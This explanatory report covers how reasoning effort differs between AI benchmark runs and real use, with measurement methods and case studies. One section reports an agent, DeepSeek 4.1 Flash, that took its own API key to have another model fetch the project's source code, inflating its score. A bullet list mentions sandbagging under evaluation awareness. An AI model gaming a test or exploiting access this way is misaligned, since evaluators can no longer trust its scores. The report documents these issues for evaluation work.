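# Differences in reasoning effort between AI benchmark runs and real use

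## Reasoning effort and how it is set

Reasoning effort is the computation a language model uses when it runs on a task, not counting the computation used to train it. It is reflected in the amount of text the model generates, the number of model calls and tool calls, and the time and cost of the task. Most current models have an effort setting (such as low, medium, high or max) that lets a user or evaluator request less or more reasoning. Evaluators can therefore run a model on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) at one effort level while users run the same model at another.

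OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported its benchmark scores in *GPT-6 Astra*, including 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. According to a note below the tables, each score is "the maximum at any effort", and OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, the interface for developers, where system prompts and tools can differ from those in ChatGPT. Plus subscribers who choose GPT-6 in an ordinary chat get GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, at no more than High effort, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. They can use Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. Developers can use Astra through the API, where it reasons at medium effort unless they request another level.

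Part of that mismatch comes from the choice of model, so GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, is a cleaner example. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a headline score of 80 on a coding index for Sol "with max reasoning". Users of Work and Codex can use max only after turning it on in their settings, and Plus subscribers can go no higher than High in ordinary chats. OpenAI later added that those chats use a slightly different version of Sol from the one in the API.

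Reporting results at top effort is normal practice, including among outside testers. When OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), Artificial Analysis ranked the new Astra against two rivals "at their top effort settings" (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do at its best, but someone choosing a model needs to know whether the result carries over, meaning that about the same performance or behaviour appears in real use.

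### How a model learns an effort setting

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model generates reasoning tokens, in which it works through the problem, before it generates the answer. Interfaces often hide the reasoning tokens, but the user usually pays for them.

The habit comes from training. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes the recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model. The model attempted mathematics and coding problems, a program checked each final answer, and the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek did not grade the working, apart from a small reward for placing it between markers, but the model still learned to write out intermediate steps, backtrack and correct itself.

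A model trained this way tends to reason at length about everything, including easy questions. To make the length adjustable, developers put an effort label into the training prompts and attach consequences to it. One method is a length penalty. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with an effort value *e* between 0 and 1 in the system message and a cost per token that depended on *e*. The company has not published the formula, but in outline the reward is

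reward = correctness − λ(*e*) × number of tokens,

where λ(*e*) is large for low effort and small for high effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 further tokens raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 85%, a gain of 0.05 in expected reward. If each token costs 0.00001, the extra reasoning costs 0.02 and training favours it. If each token costs 0.0001, it costs 0.20 and training favours stopping.

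Moonshot used a harsher rule for Kimi K3. On simple checkable tasks, a response that exceeded its token budget scored −1, worse than a wrong answer. Moonshot trained separate low, high and max effort versions for each of three kinds of work, then merged all nine into one model. The other main method is imitation, in which developers pair each effort label with example answers of the desired length. NVIDIA trained the medium mode of Nemotron 3 Ultra this way on examples generated by another model, then refined it with length-based rewards.

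OpenAI has not disclosed how reasoning effort is set in GPT-5.6. Raschka presumes that it works similarly to the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, which read the effort level from a line in the system prompt. In every documented case, the model learned in training how to respond to the effort label. DeepSeek V4's top mode, for example, uses an instruction to apply "absolute maximum" effort, but giving another model the same instruction would not reproduce the behaviour.

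### Effort requested, permitted and spent

Discussions of effort often confuse three quantities. Effort requested is the reasoning effort setting. Effort permitted is the token limit, or a similar limit on time or money, at which the software stops a run. Effort spent is the number of tokens, calls, minutes or dollars the model used.

Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate parameter puts a hard limit on total output, including reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* likewise warns that a reasoning level does not fix how much of a subscriber's allowance a task will use.

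A reasoning budget can be a poor estimate of how much a model reasons, because the model may use far fewer tokens than the budget permits. In a large experiment reported in *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) ran models on multiple-choice questions and converted each effort name into a budget of reasoning tokens: 1,024 for low, 8,192 for medium and 24,576 for high, plus 4,096 tokens for the answer. For four model families, they compared matched runs, which are runs of the same model on the same tasks that differ in only one condition. At medium, average use ranged from 590 reasoning tokens per question for GPT-5.4 to 1,611 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 7% to 20% of the budget. Moving from low to medium multiplied the budget by eight but added only 342 to 788 reasoning tokens.

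However, this finding comes from short multiple-choice questions and may not hold for long tasks with tools. On ExploitGym, where agents try to turn real software vulnerabilities into working attacks, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 24.9% of cases with a two-hour cap and 33.7% with a six-hour cap, so the two-hour cap limited its success rate.

Models can also use more or less reasoning than requested. Preet and colleagues found in their logs that GPT-5 reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they had requested no reasoning, using an average of 1,369 tokens on those questions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, notes in *Reasoning* that the setting is an upper limit for GPT-5.6 models, which may produce no reasoning tokens on a prompt they classify as easy, even at a high level.

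### One task from prompt to answer

A hypothetical example shows where effort goes when a model works with tools. A developer asks a coding agent, in one sentence, to repair a test that fails because a function misreads dates. The harness, the software around the model, adds a system prompt, a list of tools (run a command, read a file, edit a file), the medium effort setting and a limit of 20,000 output tokens.

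On the first call, the model generates 300 reasoning tokens and outputs a tool call to run the test. The harness runs it, adds the error message to the history and calls the model again. The model reasons for 100 tokens and opens the file. On the third call, it uses 700 reasoning tokens to work out that the function swaps day and month, then edits one line. On the fourth call, it reasons for 50 tokens and runs the test again, which passes. On the fifth call, it writes a two-sentence explanation without reasoning first, and the harness ends the run. The trajectory is this whole sequence of five model calls and four tool calls, with all the results. The model has generated 1,150 reasoning tokens. With the tool calls and the explanation, its total output is perhaps 1,500 tokens, under a tenth of the limit.

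The missing reasoning on the fifth call is an example of adaptive reasoning, in which the model decides case by case whether to reason and for how long. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude reasons on most requests that would benefit when effort is set to high, may skip reasoning for simple queries at medium, and keeps reasoning to a minimum at low. OpenAI also lets ChatGPT add reasoning automatically when a user has selected Instant. Two users with the same settings can therefore get quite different amounts of reasoning.

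Effort also changes what the agent does. At lower effort, Claude models make fewer and terser tool calls, and Anthropic warns that its small model Haiku 5.5 is more likely to stop early or skip a check when given a long agent prompt at low effort. In the example, the step most likely to be skipped is the second run of the test. Skipping it would save few tokens, and the developer would not know whether the fix worked.

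Two further choices concern the model's memory of its own work. Retained reasoning means keeping earlier reasoning available on later turns. If the harness discards it, the model on its third call sees the error message and the file but not the 300 tokens in which it first thought about the failure, and it may have to think them through again. Inspect, the evaluation harness that UK AISI maintains, lets the evaluator replay all earlier reasoning, only the latest block, or none. The other choice matters in longer tasks, where the history can outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Many harnesses then use compaction: they replace the history with a summary and carry on. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed, and with Astra it introduced an experimental alternative in Codex that keeps notes and leaves the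 old history searchable. (For ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, OpenAI changed two harness settings, in its words to better match real-world performance.)

### The same name for different amounts

Evaluators who compare models from several companies usually want to give them all the same effort, and the names of the settings suggest that they can. Inspect accepts one scale, from none to max, and translates it into whatever each provider supports. The table shows part of that translation, as UK AISI documents it, along with the default level.

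| Model | Request "medium" | Request "xhigh" | Request "max" | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium | xhigh | max | medium |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | xhigh | xhigh | medium |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | xhigh | max | medium |
| Claude 3.7 to 4.5 | 10,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | no effort scale |
| Gemini 4 Argon | medium | high | high | medium |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | max | max | high |
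| Mistral Medium 3.5 | high | high | high | none |

If an evaluator requests medium effort for every model in the table, the DeepSeek and Mistral models run at high. If the evaluator leaves the setting alone, effort still differs between models. Mistral's model does not reason, while Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is not in the table, reasons at max. Sometimes the provider's servers also replace the requested level with another. For example, at the time of the documentation, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran requests for low effort at high.

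Some models take a token budget instead of an effort level, and the budget for a given level depends on the software that converts it. Medium was 8,192 tokens in ReasonLab and is 10,000 in Inspect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, sets medium at half of the request's token limit, with a minimum of 1,024 and a maximum of 128,000. A developer who sets a limit of 4,000 tokens therefore gets 2,000 for reasoning, and one who sets 64,000 gets 32,000. Readers can't work out the reasoning budget from a report that gives only the word "medium".

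Effort levels and their defaults also change between versions of one company's models. Anthropic set the default for Claude Opus 5.5 at medium after earlier Opus models had defaulted to high, so software that never specified a level dropped from high to medium when its owner upgraded. Anthropic also recalibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5, and advises developers to run new tests rather than keep their old setting. The labels are not a guide to quality across OpenAI's models either, as OpenAI tells users that Astra at Low can outperform Sol at High.

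In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had several models draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 at xhigh and 88.71 at max. With the older GPT-6 Astra, it cost 18.37, 33.85 and 63.21 cents. Going from high to max therefore multiplied the cost by 7.7 on the newer model and by 3.4 on the older one. These figures come from single drawings, and another attempt might give other ratios, but they are reason enough to record a run's cost as well as its effort label.

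### Where an effort gap can come from

The effort gap is the difference in effort between a benchmark run and real use, usually given as a ratio. A model that uses 40,000 output tokens per task in a benchmark and 10,000 in real use has a gap of 4. A model shows effort consistency if its ratio on matched tasks stays close to 1, within a margin stated in advance. A gap has five possible sources, and several may contribute at once.

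- Settings and limits: the evaluator selects max and a generous token limit, while the user stays on the default or runs into the limits of a subscription.
- The harness: test software and product may differ in their prompts and tools, in whether they retain reasoning, and in when they compact the history or end a run.
- Tuning for the benchmark: a developer may train the model on similar tasks, or adjust the prompt and tools until the score rises, and either can change how long the model works.
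- The model's reaction to a test: a model may recognise, in what it writes or only in how it behaves, that somebody is probably testing it. This is evaluation awareness. Such a model might work harder than usual, or it might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
- A different mix of tasks: benchmark problems are often harder than the requests users send, and a model with adaptive reasoning will spend more on them even if every setting is identical. A gap from this source alone can coexist with a score that carries over perfectly well to equally hard work.

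## Measuring effort in tests and in use

Comparing token counts from a test and from real use can show an effort gap but not explain it, because several factors can change the count. To separate these factors, an evaluator needs to record the conditions of each run in the same way in both settings.

### What to record for each run

The table shows a possible record for the date-function repair described earlier. The reasoning and output counts come from that example, and the other entries are invented. The cost is based on the GPT-5.5 prices that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues list in *TraceLab* (2026): $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. Cached input is text that the provider has already processed for an earlier call and can reuse, so it charges less for it.

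| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | GPT-5.5, 3 June 2026 |
| Effort setting | medium, requested explicitly |
| Token limit | 20,000 output tokens |
| Harness | name, version, settings for retained reasoning and compaction |
| Reasoning tokens | 1,150 |
| Output tokens, including reasoning | 1,500 |
| New input tokens | 10,200 |
| Cached input tokens | 31,600 |
| Model calls | 5 |
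| Tool calls | 4 |
| Failed or repeated calls | 0 |
| Time | 48 seconds, 14 of them in tools |
| Cost | $0.11 at list prices on that date |
| Reason for ending | final answer, no limit reached |

A record for Claude Opus 4.8 should state whether thinking was on as well as the effort level, because Anthropic leaves thinking off until the developer turns it on. In the price list that Zhu and colleagues used, writing input to the cache costs more than ordinary input for Claude models. *FlowPlan* (2026), a study of ways to make coding agents cheaper, therefore splits its token counts into new input, cache writes, cache reads and output. It also includes the auxiliary calls that some methods make outside the main loop.

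A measure of effort needs a rule for counting failed calls. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) keeps two totals. The first includes only the last successful attempt at each request, which is closer to what the task required. The second includes every attempt that returned usage data, which is closer to what the user pays for. The study separately counts another 35 requests that failed or returned no usage data.

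Why a model stopped generating matters because a token limit can distort both the score and the effort figure. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the output limit.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Answers cut off by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
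| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

When the evaluator limits output to 256 tokens, the score depends on that limit as well as the model's ability. The effort figure is also too low, because some answers were cut off, and nobody knows how long they would have become. Verma recommends reporting the limit, the median and high percentiles of output length, the share of outputs that reached the limit and the stopping conditions.

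### What each measure misses

Reasoning tokens are the most direct measure of how much a model reasons. The count may be available even when the text is hidden. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that the usage data for each response include the exact number as part of the output count. Anthropic's *extended thinking* explains that Claude 4 models return a summary while the user pays for the full reasoning, so the billed count will not match the visible text. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, the interface omits Claude Mythos Preview's thinking text unless the developer asks for a summary. An empty reasoning field therefore does not show that the model skipped reasoning, and evaluators should take the count from the usage data.

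Usage data also differ in how they report reasoning tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, Codex reported reasoning tokens separately, while Claude Code reported only an output total that included them. A developer's complaint on Google's forum, *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, shows a Gemini response with 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175. The remaining 142 are unlabeled and presumably reasoning tokens. A response from the same model through Google's Vertex AI listed 78 reasoning tokens and 21 completion tokens, so the completion count there must exclude reasoning. Adding the two counts gives the correct output total for Vertex AI but would count reasoning twice for OpenAI's interface. Checking whether the parts add up to the total usually shows whether the completion count includes reasoning.

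Outsiders also cannot confirm that a reported count is true. *Token Inflation* (2026) tested three proposed schemes for auditing such counts and found that a dishonest provider could inflate them without being detected. This is not evidence that any provider does so. If a provider inflated every count by the same percentage, the error would cancel out in a ratio between test and use.

Counting **output tokens**, including reasoning tokens, avoids most of these labelling problems. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) measures effort this way and leaves out input tokens because the benchmark prompt and the harness largely determine them. However, models divide text into tokens differently. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applied several mainstream tokenizers to one model's complete output and found differences of at most 10%. That is far too small to explain why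 DeepSeek V4 Flash at max used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at medium on the OckBench problems, but it could outweigh a 5% gap between two models. In a comparison of one model with itself, the tokenizer matters only if it changed between versions.

**Input tokens** mostly measure how often the model rereads its history. The harness sends the whole history with every call, which is why the short repair above has 41,800 input tokens for 1,500 of output. In the agent sessions analyzed in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), cache reads made up 94.75% of all tokens and output 0.36%. Cache reads per turn rose from 70,000 in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last, while output per turn stayed roughly constant. Adding input and output together can therefore make the task with less reasoning look like the one with more. A user's small request late in a long session can use more total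 tokens than a benchmark task, which usually starts with an empty history, even though the request takes much less reasoning.

Caching can make real use cost more than a benchmark run even when the model does the same reasoning. Providers delete cached text after a while, and people take breaks, whereas automated benchmark runs seldom pause for long. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the TraceLab logs that the cached share of a call's input averaged 96% when less than a minute had passed since the previous call, 70% after 5 to 15 minutes and 17% after more than an hour. If the developer in the example had to approve the edit and went to lunch first, the 9,000 cached tokens in the fourth call would become new input, and the run would cost 15 cents instead of 11 with the same reasoning.

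**Tool calls** show what the additional effort went into. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), raising the effort setting from low to xhigh added 23 actions per run. More than half of the added actions were exploring and reading files, while the number of formal test runs barely rose. However, some runs use more tokens but make fewer tool calls. Counts from different harnesses are also hard to compare because the tools differ. For example, Codex has a tool that the model often calls just to wait for an earlier command to finish.

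**Time** depends heavily on things other than reasoning. In the TraceLab logs, tools accounted for about 60% of the time users waited for a response, and generation speed varied widely even for histories of similar length. Time is worth recording mainly because some runs have a time limit.

Many users care about **cost**, but it changes whenever a provider changes its prices. Wani and colleagues date their prices to late May 2026, and later readers can apply new prices to the token counts if the record keeps each type of token separate. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. Du and colleagues estimated that a run of their 200 problems cost $12.60 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at max effort and $9.50 with GPT-5.4 at medium effort, although DeepSeek's price per token was much lower. Using fewer tokens can also increase cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and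 colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results increased cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

Output tokens, including reasoning tokens, are the best main measure for most comparisons of reasoning effort. The other fields help explain any differences.

### Repeats, medians and the upper tail

A model's effort can vary widely between runs of the same task under the same conditions. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Total tokens differed by a factor of up to 30, but that is the worst case among thousands of sets of runs, so the twofold figure is a better guide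 to an ordinary task. The most expensive problems also varied most between repeats. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) also reports large variation between repeats in a separate experiment.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues asked earlier reasoning models the same questions up to five times. They often found large differences in token use even when every answer was correct, which they call "cost nondeterminism". Failed runs that go on too long therefore don't fully explain the variation.

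A rough calculation shows how much this matters when comparing two conditions. If the logarithm of a run's cost varies normally between repeats, a twofold difference between the extremes of four runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.34, or roughly 40% on the ordinary scale. With one run per task in each condition, and a change that affects all tasks alike, the estimated ratio has a 95% margin of a little over 20% for 20 tasks and about 10% for 100. A difference of 10% on 20 tasks could easily be chance. (A later section deals with statistical tests on paired runs.)

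A few very long runs can also dominate a mean. For example, four invented runs of 9,000, 11,000, 12,000 and 48,000 tokens have a mean of 20,000, well above three of the four, and a median of 11,500. Wani and colleagues report an extreme case in which a version of Grok without reasoning generated 870,000 output tokens on an instruction-following benchmark, while the version with reasoning generated 48,000. They suspected a fault such as an endless loop and excluded the pair from their averages. Evaluators who exclude a run like this should say so, because users may encounter the same fault.

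The median can hide differences in the longest runs. *GameLogicBench* (2026) ran the same models in three harnesses and counted tool calls per session. Kimi K3's median was 21.5 in Claude Code, 21 in Codex and 20.5 in OpenCode, but its 90th percentiles were 74.9, 53.5 and 120.8 respectively. A user choosing between Codex and OpenCode would notice little difference in a typical session, but the longest tenth of sessions would involve far more tool calls in OpenCode.

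Evaluators should report the mean, the median and the 90th percentile. The 99th percentile is useful only with many hundreds of runs, because with 100 runs it depends on just one or two of them. If 15% of runs hit a token limit, the mean and the 90th percentile are too low, but the median is still correct.

### What usage data show

The most detailed public figures for effort in real use come from programming. Zhu and colleagues released logs of their own everyday work with Claude Code and Codex, covering 4,265 sessions by 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. They distinguish a session, which may last for days, from a request, which is one instruction from the user and everything the agent does in response. The costs below are what the tokens would have cost at API list prices.

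| Cost | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | $9.70 | $0.61 | $13.40 | $178 |
| Per request | $1.01 | $0.33 | $2.44 | $9.33 |

Cache reads made up 59.5% of this cost and output only 11.2%. Requests involved a mean of 10.8 tool calls but a median of only two. Total output divided by the number of requests is a little under 5,000 tokens, including reasoning. These figures come from researchers who build computer systems, and people in other professions may make quite different requests.

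*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers more people, with almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. It relates effort to how much code developers kept. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, the median was 2.7 million tokens and $2.71 per 100 lines. When human and agent both contributed, the median cost was $0.92. The developers had all chosen to publish their session logs, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely are missing. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved. If abandoned sessions resemble those failures, SWE-chat's figures understate effort in real use.

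A company's data on agent use can be complete and still lack the information needed for a comparison. Agarwal and colleagues studied five weeks of agent use by 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Engineers at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. Even among weeks with similar numbers of commits (saved changes to the code), the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th. The logs contain the time, model and token count of each call but not its purpose, and the organisation that pays for an agent usually sees no more than this. It can calculate effort per engineer per week but would have to collect more data to calculate effort per task.

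Providers can see far more. *SMetric* (2026) analyses every request that reached two large clusters serving a commercial coding agent between 10:00 and 12:00 on 29 May 2026. The records group requests into sessions and identify whether a person or the agent triggered each request. The text is scrambled because the provider's privacy policy limited what the researchers could collect. Only providers can measure, across all their users, how many requests run at each effort setting, how much reasoning each setting produces on everyday requests and how often a limit cuts a run short. An outside evaluator can measure these things for one company or a group of volunteers, which gives an estimate of the effort gap for that group.

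### The ratio R

With comparable records from both settings, the effort gap is

R = mean effort per task in the test ÷ mean effort per task in use.

Both means must use the same measure and the same unit of work. A benchmark task usually corresponds to one request, while the sessions in the TraceLab logs contained 9.2 requests on average, so dividing the effort of a task by the effort of a whole session would make R far too small. But when a user needs three requests to complete the equivalent of one benchmark task, the denominator should include the effort of all three.

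The ratio of the medians is also worth reporting. Suppose every benchmark run costs about $1. The mean request in the TraceLab logs costs about the same, so R is about 1, and a company that multiplied the benchmark cost per run by its number of requests would get roughly the right bill. The median request costs only about a third as much, so the ratio of the medians is about 3, and most requests get much less effort than the benchmark tasks did.

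### Splitting R into factors

An evaluator can find out where a gap comes from by changing one condition at a time, starting with the benchmark's conditions and ending with those of real use. The following figures are invented.

| Condition changed | Mean output tokens | Factor | Share on a log scale | Share of tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: benchmark tasks, benchmark harness, max effort | 24,000 | – | – | – |
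| Default effort | 12,000 | 2 | 39% | 60% |
| Product harness | 8,000 | 1.5 | 23% | 20% |
| Tasks reworded as ordinary requests | 6,400 | 1.25 | 12% | 8% |
| Real user tasks | 4,000 | 1.6 | 26% | 12% |

Each factor is the mean before the change divided by the mean after it. Multiplying the factors gives R = 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.6 = 6, which equals 24,000 ÷ 4,000.

Published results show roughly how much individual factors can matter. On the problems that Du and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 averaged 13,271 output tokens at xhigh and 4,692 at medium, a factor of 2.8 from the effort setting alone. GameLogicBench compared harnesses and found that GPT-5.6 Sol made a median of 29.5 tool calls in Claude Code, 19 in OpenCode and 13.5 in Codex. The highest median is 2.2 times the lowest, though the ratio of tokens may differ. Kimi K3's median hardly changed between the same three harnesses, so evaluators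 can't assume that a harness factor measured on one model applies to another.

The first three changes were measured on matched runs, but the last was not, because it replaces the tasks themselves. Its factor of 1.6 therefore includes every remaining difference between benchmark tasks and everyday work. Adjusting for difficulty would have limited benefit, because Bai and colleagues found a modest correlation (0.32) between experts' difficulty ratings and token use. In their study, 6.7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Tuning for the benchmark also has no separate row. Its effect is part of the harness factor if the developer adjusted the prompt or tools, and probably part of the last factor if training on similar tasks changed how long the model works on them.

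Each percentage on a log scale is the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of R. For the effort setting, this is ln 2 ÷ ln 6 = 0.693 ÷ 1.792, or 39%. The shares sum to 100% because logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The last column instead shows each factor's share of the 20,000 tokens removed between the first row and the last. The effort setting's share there is 60%, largely because the evaluator changed it first, when there were the most tokens to remove. If the evaluator had changed it last and it had again halved the total, it would have removed 4,000 tokens, or 20%.

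On a log scale, the order of the changes makes no difference if each change multiplies effort by the same factor under all conditions, but often the factor depends on the other conditions. Suppose the benchmark harness requires a final check that uses 4,000 tokens at any effort level. At default effort, moving to the product harness cuts the mean from 12,000 to 8,000, the factor of 1.5 in the table. At max effort, it would cut the mean from 24,000 to 20,000, a factor of only 1.2. An evaluator who changed the harness first would then find a factor of 2.5 for the effort setting, from 20,000 to 8,000. The two factors still multiply to 3 and R is still 6, but the setting's share rises from 39% to 51% and the harness's share falls from 23% to 10%.

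Neither order is more correct. An evaluator can run both and average the logarithms, which gives the effort setting a 45% share and the harness 16%. Doing this for all four changes would mean covering 24 orders and 16 combinations of conditions, some of them impractical, such as running real users' requests in a benchmark harness. The evaluator can instead reverse only the two changes they control, the setting and the harness, and publish both sets of shares. This takes one more set of runs, in this case the benchmark tasks at max effort in the product harness.

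## Comparing the effort allowed in the test with the effort allowed in use

The effort setting and the limits on a run are the easiest possible sources of an effort gap to check, because an evaluator can often look them up without running the model. The test score may overstate the performance users get if the test allows more effort than they have, and understate it if the test allows less.

### Finding the setting and the limit behind a score

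The effort setting is often part of the name of the tested configuration. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a score of 65 on the company's Intelligence Index at max effort, with each task taking 44.1 minutes and costing $26.54. Developers using the model through the API get high effort unless they request another level. Anthropic recommends starting at high with this model because that setting already provides most of the gain in capability. It suggests using max only to test the limit of the model's capability, or for unusual tasks where neither delay nor cost is a concern. A user at the default should therefore expect a little less than 65, but measuring the difference would require a run at high.

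Published benchmark results often don't include the limits set on a test run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked the test conditions in 61 published sources, including papers, model documentation and leaderboards. They found no stated token limit in 69% of the sources, no stated time limit in 77% and no stated limit on turns in 93%. In these cases, the evaluator may have set no limit or may not have reported it.

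Some sources give a limit in minutes or turns instead of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to tokens by counting how many their own runs had used when the limit would have applied. Terminal-Bench 2.0 allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, which came to about 1 million to 7.3 million tokens. Evaluators of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, allow 50 to 250 turns, which came to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens.

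Two token limits may not be comparable either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts every input, output and reasoning token equally. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) sets a budget of 5 million tokens but counts each output token as two tokens and each cached input token as a tenth of a token. The date-function repair from earlier, with 10,200 new input tokens, 31,600 cached and 1,500 output, would count as 43,300 tokens under the first method, 16,360 under the second and 1,500 under a limit on output alone.

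The effort setting also needs to be considered together with the output token limit. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), one model questions another, and the questioner normally runs at high effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high used 30,000 to 61,000 reasoning tokens on a single call and reached its limit of 64,000 output tokens before it finished the answer. Raising the limit did not help, because the model reasoned for longer and used up the higher limit too. The researchers ran it at medium instead, and it did better than both other models did at high.

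### A test that allows more: coding agents on Rails

The clearest comparison of default and maximum effort comes from the team behind Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, September 2026) reports the results of raising the effort setting on a benchmark the team had already run at each provider's default. The benchmark has 20 tickets, each asking for a new feature in an application called Fizzy. Each model attempts every ticket three times, making 60 runs per model. Every run uses the same harness and the same agent, whose only tool is a command line, and hidden tests score the result (Ruby on Rails, *Rails is built for AI*).

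| Model | Effort setting | Runs solved | Total cost | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium → max | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 | 9 → 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high → max | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 | 23 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high → max | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 | 24 → 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium → max | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 | 11 → 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium → max | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 | 3 → 19 |
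| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium → high | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 | 27 → 25 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium → max | 10% → 20% | $158 → $782 | 12 → 20 |
| Grok 4.6 | high → xhigh | 15% → 17% | $254 → $395 | 17 → 24 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | high → max | 12% → 17% | $23 → $33 | 27 → 39 |

Two other models, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3, run at max by default, so their scores (15% and 13%) stayed the same. The max runs cost about $4,100 in total, compared with $2,250 for the defaults. The default total seems to include GLM and Kimi, since the nine models in the table add up to only about $1,950. For those nine, the cost was slightly more than double at max.

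Some of the differences in scores could be chance. In an earlier *Agents on Rails* report, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) estimated the noise at about 5 points per score for 21 tasks with three attempts each. If the noise is similar here, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 7 points. The differences for Opus, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek are within that range. The gains for Luna and Astra are well outside it, and those for Sol and Muse are probably real.

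The gains are uneven partly because the top setting adds very different amounts of reasoning. It increased reasoning tokens per step by roughly 3 to 8 times on OpenAI's models, about 60% on Claude Opus, 25% on Grok and 3% on Gemini. But Fable used about twice the time and money at max and solved exactly as many runs as at its default setting, failing the same tickets on the same checks. People who use Fable at the default setting therefore do no worse on these tickets.

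Luna, by contrast, solved none of the tickets at medium effort, its default, where it took 19 steps and three minutes per run. At max it took 90 steps, ran the test suite five times as often and solved 16 of 60 runs (27%), at an average cost of 49 cents per run. Because that score is one point behind Sol's, a developer might reasonably choose Luna for its low price and then leave it at medium. On the smaller tasks of the team's August benchmark, however, Luna solved 73% of runs at its default, so how much a user loses from the lower setting depends on how much work the task needs.

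DeepSeek 4.1 Flash at first solved 22 of 60 runs at max, or 37%, which would have put it in second place. The team read the trajectories and found that in 14 of the 22 solved runs, the agent had taken the API key for its own model and used it to have another model look up Fizzy's source code on GitHub. After the team closed this loophole, the model solved 10 runs at max and 7 at default. An evaluator who looked only at the original scores would have attributed the whole rise from 12% at default to 37% at max to effort. The team also regraded every run, because the harness had been restoring old tests that some complete features no longer passed.

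At the max setting, two of Fable's runs reached the 90-minute limit and three of Muse's reached a $60 cost ceiling, so even these scores are not quite what the models would achieve without these limits.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Unlike the Rails team, who knew which setting they had changed, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did not know what had changed when they began to complain in March 2026 that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three changes in the product. None affected the API, so an evaluator who tested the same models through the API would have found no decline.

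The first change was to the default effort. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. Some users then reported that the model used too many tokens and occasionally reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. On March 4 the company made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

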